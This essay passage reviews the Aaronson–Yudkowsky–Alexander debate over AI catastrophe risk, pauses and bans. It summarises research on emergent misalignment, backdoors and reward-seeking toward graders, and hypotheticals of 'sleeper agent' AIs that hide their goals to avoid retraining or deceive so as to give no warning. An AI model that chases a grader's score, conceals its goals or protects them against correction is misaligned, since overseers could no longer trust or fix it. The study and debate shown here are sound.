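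Later experimenters got cleaner results by replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in three families of models from different companies, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. A surprisingly small change was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. The change was a single correction made with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's existing numbers alone and adds a correction to them. In LoRA's smallest form, rank 1, which was used here, the correction to a grid of numbers is the product of two lists. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, that means choosing 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million.

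This partly supports Aaronson. If a model stored its values as unrelated habits, training it on bad medical advice would only teach it to give bad medical advice. The bad behaviour spreads, which suggests that the model learned from human writing how different kinds of bad behaviour go together. This is roughly what one would expect if it learned facts and values together. But Aaronson also thought that someone normally has to work to separate intelligence from good goals. Here it took very little work, and such a small change is unlikely to have erased much of what the model knew about the world or about ethics.

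It may even take extra effort to keep a narrow fault from spreading. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also describes work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who looked for ways to fine-tune a model on a narrow fault without spoiling the rest of its behaviour. They added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. This kind of penalty can keep a model's other answers close to what they were while it learns the narrow task. So it seems possible to contain the damage, but the trainer has to do so deliberately.

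In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result by changing the training schedule. They found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. The misalignment was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. Part of this pattern existed before the harmful fine-tuning, since the researchers could predict how well aligned an answer would be from the internal activity that the question produced in the original model. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in moderately to highly similar directions on the training examples and on the unrelated test questions.

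That is evidence of a link inside the model, and it concerns directions, as Aaronson's metaphor does. But it links one kind of bad behaviour to another, while Aaronson's thesis is about intelligence and good behaviour. To test his thesis, researchers would have to vary the intelligence. Jeff Starr suggested a way to do this in one of the last comments on Aaronson's post. He asked whether GPT-5 would need less fine-tuning than GPT-4 to curb hurtful speech if both began with the same training data. If intelligence improves goals, the more capable model should need less.

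### Pleasing the grader

Yudkowsky's question about what an AI does for its operators when they aren't watching is close to one that researchers now study as reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a grader, either a person or another program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might come to care about the task or the user, or to aim at whatever it believes the grader rewards. These aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart.

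Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A reward-seeker should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. But if a model comes to believe that the grader prefers one way of writing loops in a program, and adopts it, the model may be chasing reward or may have inferred that the user likes it too. So the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents stating as fact that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, then watched whose preference it followed. Because these beliefs came from training and not from the prompt, the model had less reason to suspect a test and behave accordingly.

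They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Much as Aaronson had predicted, the model learned what to aim for as it learned to do tasks, but it increasingly aimed for a high score. This is the best experimental support so far for Yudkowsky's side of the argument about training. But it comes from one run of one model, and companies give the models they release safety training, which might weaken the tendency or only hide it. Pursuing a high score is also far less extreme than killing people to get one.

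These experiments provide much less evidence about whether a mind would correct a bad goal on reflection. The nearest case is work by Chua and colleagues (2025), also covered in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They used a backdoor, a trigger that switches bad behaviour on, to produce emergent misalignment in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models still misbehaved after thinking at length, even though their training data presumably included a great deal of moral philosophy. But they were thinking about how to answer a question, and had not been asked to reconsider their goals. A closer test would give models of increasing ability the same bad goal and some control over their next round of training, then count how many chose to give the goal up. Aaronson's view implies that abler models would do so more often. Yudkowsky would expect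 them to protect the goal more skilfully, and perhaps to conceal that they were doing so.

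## How likely is catastrophe, and should AI development stop?

### Two figures of 2%

Early in 2023 Aaronson published two similar numbers with different meanings. One is his Faust parameter, the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, which he put at up to 0.02 (2%) on 22 February. It is not a forecast. Someone with a Faust parameter of 2% should welcome the research if they think the real risk is 0.1%, and oppose it if they think the risk is 50%.

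One early commenter thought that nobody could reasonably put the danger below 30%, and that Aaronson should therefore oppose GPT by his own 2% limit. The commenter asked him for an explicit estimate. Mowshowitz took the 2% to be Aaronson's estimate of the danger and asked why it was so low.

Aaronson answered on 6 March that the probability depended on how the question was worded. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and collapsing ecosystems. He also expected AI to be involved in any such catastrophe, since it would be part of everything people did. He compared this with Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which may have helped Donald Trump win in 2016 without being the main cause. He wrote that survivors could still argue about how much AI had contributed.

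Aaronson gave a figure of about 2% only for the narrower question of whether the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Asked what that meant, he said his extreme caution might look like "reckless abandon" to Yudkowsky.

If the AI race causes extinction in two of a hundred possible futures and prevents it in two others, humanity survives equally often with or without the race, and the choice depends on AI's ordinary benefits. But Aaronson pictures survivors around a fire, so some of the disasters he had in mind would leave people alive to rebuild. Preventing one of those is worth less than preventing extinction, so equal chances of AI preventing disaster and causing extinction don't quite balance.

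The commenter dankane conceded that someone pessimistic enough about other dangers might think AI more likely to save civilization than to destroy it. But dankane did not see how a few loose human analogies could make anyone nearly 98% sure that AI would not destroy it.

Mowshowitz soon replied that Aaronson's 2% included futures in which nobody builds such an AI, so the risk if somebody does build one must be higher. (If there were a 50% chance of somebody building one, the risk once it was built would be 4%.) Even if he granted everything Aaronson had written about goals and morality, Mowshowitz would still have guessed about 25%, because so much else could go wrong. But he agreed that the danger from AI should be weighed against the dangers it might avert, and said that if he believed the 2% he would accept that trade and throw a party. He and Aaronson disagreed much more about the size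 of the risk than about what to do about a risk of a given size.

Tom Bouely objected, asking whether Aaronson would really accept a 2% risk to his children's lives in exchange for the answers to great questions. Aaronson replied that the answers might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from something that would otherwise kill them. Another commenter, Nepeta, thought people who wanted very long lives would do better to have their brains preserved and wait for slow, careful AI development.

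Nepeta's suggestion of waiting matters even to readers who doubt that brain preservation works, because AI could be delayed rather than abandoned. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would end death, a 16-month delay would mean about 80 million more deaths, or 1% of the people now alive, so the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile. But this calculation counts only people now alive and assumes that AI would end death. Anyone who also counts future generations, or doubts that assumption, has much more reason to wait.

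### Betting everything

In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson had compared people who wanted to shut GPT down to the antinuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s. He wrote that the activists were sure they were saving the world, but that by making nuclear power slow and expensive to build, they increased the use of fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis. Replying in early March, Alexander agreed that fear had often held back good technology and that new technology was usually an excellent bet, but argued that nobody should stake everything on a single bet, however good.

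Alexander was drawing on the Kelly criterion, a rule for what fraction of their money a gambler should stake on each of a series of bets. The best fraction is p − (1 − p)/b, where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. For an even-money bet with a 98% chance of success, b is 1 and the fraction is 0.98 − 0.02, or 96%. The gambler keeps 4% back to recover from a loss. Staking everything each time gives a higher average result, but only because a few enormous winnings make up for the cases where the gambler loses everything. The chance of surviving ten such bets is 0.98 to the tenth power, about 82%, and after 35 bets it falls below half. In Alexander's view, pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

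The calculation for repeated bets doesn't apply directly to Aaronson's forecast, because his 2% covers the entire AI race, not each new model. It is a better argument against using 2% as a general standard, since a civilization that accepted a 2% risk of extinction for every promising technology would probably not last long.

Several of Alexander's readers thought the Kelly criterion supported Aaronson instead. One pointed out that AI research consists of many separate projects, such as ChatGPT and the chess program Stockfish, so people can make small bets and raise the stakes only while things go well. This works as long as people can recover from each failure, but Alexander was worried about a failure that nobody survives. Another reader remarked that a gambler can always leave the casino, whereas a laboratory that stops can't prevent its rivals from continuing. Mowshowitz thought the comparison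 with gambling hid how much Aaronson and Alexander agreed. As he read them, both would wait if the risk were 10% and eventually go ahead if it were 1%.

One reader of Alexander's blog was alarmed that Aaronson, a safety researcher at OpenAI, would accept a 2% risk, and wondered what figure Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, would accept. Aaronson was describing a trade he might make in a thought experiment, not setting a safety standard for OpenAI. The reader's concern is still important, because a few companies were choosing a level of risk for everyone else.

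### Why Alexander said 33%

In his Astral Codex Ten essay of 13 March 2023, Alexander listed other people's estimates, of which Aaronson's 2% was the lowest. The philosopher William MacAskill gave 3%. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace gave 5–10%, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave 10–20%. Alexander put the average person working on alignment at about 30%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35% and Yudkowsky apparently above 90%. Alexander's own estimate was 33%, though he admitted that he went back and forth on it more than he could justify.

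He expected people to survive mainly because weaker AIs would be able to protect them before any AI could kill everyone. This argument doesn't depend on whether learning improves a machine's goals. To kill everyone, an AI would have to invent a superweapon in secret while people tried to stop it, which he thought would take more ability than Einstein or John von Neumann had. Companies would first build many weaker AIs, some as able as those two men, and most would do useful work for people even if their goals were slightly wrong. Millions of them might solve alignment, or prepare vaccines against a virus before a hostile AI could turn it into a weapon. They would also have all the computing power and data that people could give them, while the hostile AI had to hide. He imagined AIs of human genius in the 2030s and ones able to kill everyone in the 2040s.

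In his pessimistic case, some of the helpful AIs are "sleeper agents". He imagined an AI that engineers had trained to make cake, but that wanted a particular arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this desire 94%, and a useless crystal satisfies it 99.9%. If the AI knew that people would retrain it if it made crystals, it would keep baking cake and wait for a chance to make them. If people asked such an AI to solve alignment, it might give a convincing but wrong answer.

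Alexander's estimate depended on several further questions, including whether people can check a solution they could not have invented. Many students can use calculus, which took Newton to devise, but it took Einstein to notice the flaw in Newton's theory of gravity. The estimate also depended on how early AIs would start to pursue one goal single-mindedly. He expected people to die if that happened at an IQ of around 150, but to muddle through if it happened at 1,000. He was also fairly hopeful that hostile AIs would fail to unite, since an AI that wanted sugar crystals and one that wanted protein crystals would have no more in common than communists and fascists do.

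Later evidence of reward-seeking makes the problem of checking AI answers look more serious. Aiming for a high score can lead a model to give a convincing answer, whether or not it is correct, wherever its grader can't tell the difference. This can happen even if the model has no plan to betray anyone.

### A pause or a shutdown

The signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause wanted to give safety research time to catch up, and they wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. They included Stuart Russell, who had long warned about superintelligence, and Gary Marcus, who had long criticised language models as unreliable.

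In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) respected the signatories of the call for a six-month pause and thought the pause would be better than nothing. But he was concerned with what would happen after AI surpassed human intelligence, and he expected everyone to die if anyone built such a system under anything like present conditions. He argued that engineers would have to succeed on the first critical try because, unlike in most fields, nobody would be left to learn from the first serious failure. He thought the AI field had no plan for doing so, and that the authorities would close it the next day if it had to meet the standards for an ordinary road bridge.

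He therefore demanded an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down large clusters of graphics processors (the chips used to train AI), track chip sales and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. If a country defied the ban, he said, others should be willing to destroy its data centre in an airstrike. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* he wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

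These demands make more sense given his estimate. Suppose that enforcing a ban adds ten percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. In expectation, the ban kills 5% of the people alive. If it cuts the risk of extinction from 90% to 40%, it saves ten times as many people as it kills. If the risk is only 2% to begin with, even a perfect ban would kill more people than it saved. At Alexander's 33%, the ban would be worthwhile if it removed more than about 15% of the danger. These figures are invented and leave out the good that AI might do, but they show why people who all want to save lives can reach opposite conclusions. The result depends as much on whether the ban works as on how great the danger is.

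### The coherent reason

Aaronson replied on 30 March in a post asking that any shutdown of AI scaling be "for a coherent reason". He thought advanced AI might eventually need the same safeguards as nuclear weapons, and said some people inside OpenAI had forcefully argued for slowing down. But he wanted the signatories to answer four questions, which he said Yudkowsky's followers could answer easily, although he didn't share their premises. In the comments, Alexis Hunt answered from a quite different position, worried about disrupted industries, unfair hiring software and outdated law.

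| Aaronson's question | Yudkowsky's answer, according to Aaronson | Hunt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would your reasoning also have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet? | No, because only AI could become to us as we are to orangutans. | It applies to any technology whose known dangers the law isn't ready for. |
| Why six months? | It is far too short, but better than nothing. | Eighteen months would be long enough to write rules and short enough to force the work. |
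| When would it be safe to resume? | When people can explain mathematically why their AIs won't do anything bad. | When regulation covers the known dangers. |
| Did you ridicule GPT until last week? | No. GPT-4 is frightening because it is impressive. | No. |

Aaronson's last question was for signatories who had dismissed GPT as a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together without understanding them. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was stupid, he asked, wouldn't a smarter GPT-5 be safer? He said he would have been less confused if they had openly argued that governments should also have slowed the printing press to prevent Europe's religious wars, and radio to prevent Hitler's rise. Otherwise, he thought, they needed to show that AI posed a near-term danger unlike that of any earlier technology, except perhaps nuclear weapons.

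Hunt's answers show that this choice was too narrow. Someone can support a short pause because legislators need time, without expecting extinction or wishing that governments had controlled the printing press. Hunt acknowledged a weakness in this case, doubting that the United States government could produce suitable rules. Other commenters feared that a pause would only give China a lead.

On 1 April Aaronson returned to the critics who called language models worthless. He argued that they could also think the models terribly dangerous only if they assumed that most people were "complete morons". Tim McCormack replied that criminals were already using AI to imitate voices in scams, and that people don't have to be morons to fall for them. Another commenter, Tyson, gave a better reason for an early pause than most of the signatories had. Tyson argued that once hospitals, businesses and armies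 depend on a technology, stopping it causes an emergency, so 2023 might be the last chance to pause AI without major disruption.

Aaronson also explained why Yudkowsky's forecast did not persuade him to sign. Yudkowsky had written about his partner's grief at the thought that their daughter might never grow up. Aaronson had two young children himself, but he found too many gaps in a story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with their deaths. He could fill the gaps with his imagination, but he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 leading to humanity's rescue, and he couldn't see why the first story was a thousand or a million times likelier. A commenter named Pat objected that the first story didn't have to be likelier, since a 50% chance of doom would be enough to justify Yudkowsky's plan. Pat was right that 50% would be enough, but Aaronson could think the two stories equally likely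 and still give each only a 2% chance, with most of the remaining probability on some less dramatic future.

Aaronson's conditions for changing his mind are harder to defend. A single major tragedy might win him over to a pause, and in February he had suggested letting curiosity outweigh fear until the harm from chatbots reached at least 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Waiting for harm is a sensible way to regulate a product whose failures start small, but it offers little protection against the failure Yudkowsky described. Alexander had explained two weeks earlier why a warning might never come: a capable AI with bad goals would avoid any failure that alerted people. Aaronson's policy therefore relied on his expectation that AIs would be bad at deception before they became good at it. Hunt objected instead that AI would do most of its harm through many small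 injuries, which never add up to a single tragedy.

### Later views

Aaronson has since admitted one large mistake about timing. Years before the 2023 exchange, he had told Yudkowsky that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, he conceded that he should have taken more seriously the possibility that AI would start to transform civilization within a decade, and said he went over the error every day. Someone can accept this correction without thinking extinction any more likely, but it removes one reason for reassurance, because a danger thousands of years away would have left plenty of time for safety research.

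In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander later considers how quickly powerful AI would spread. He notes that companies adopt computers slowly because they need specialists to install and secure them, but a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself and even train the staff. He considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer delay. If he is right, governments can still affect the pace without the kind of ban Yudkowsky wants.

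Yudkowsky still wants an international halt to AI development, which he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares called for in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
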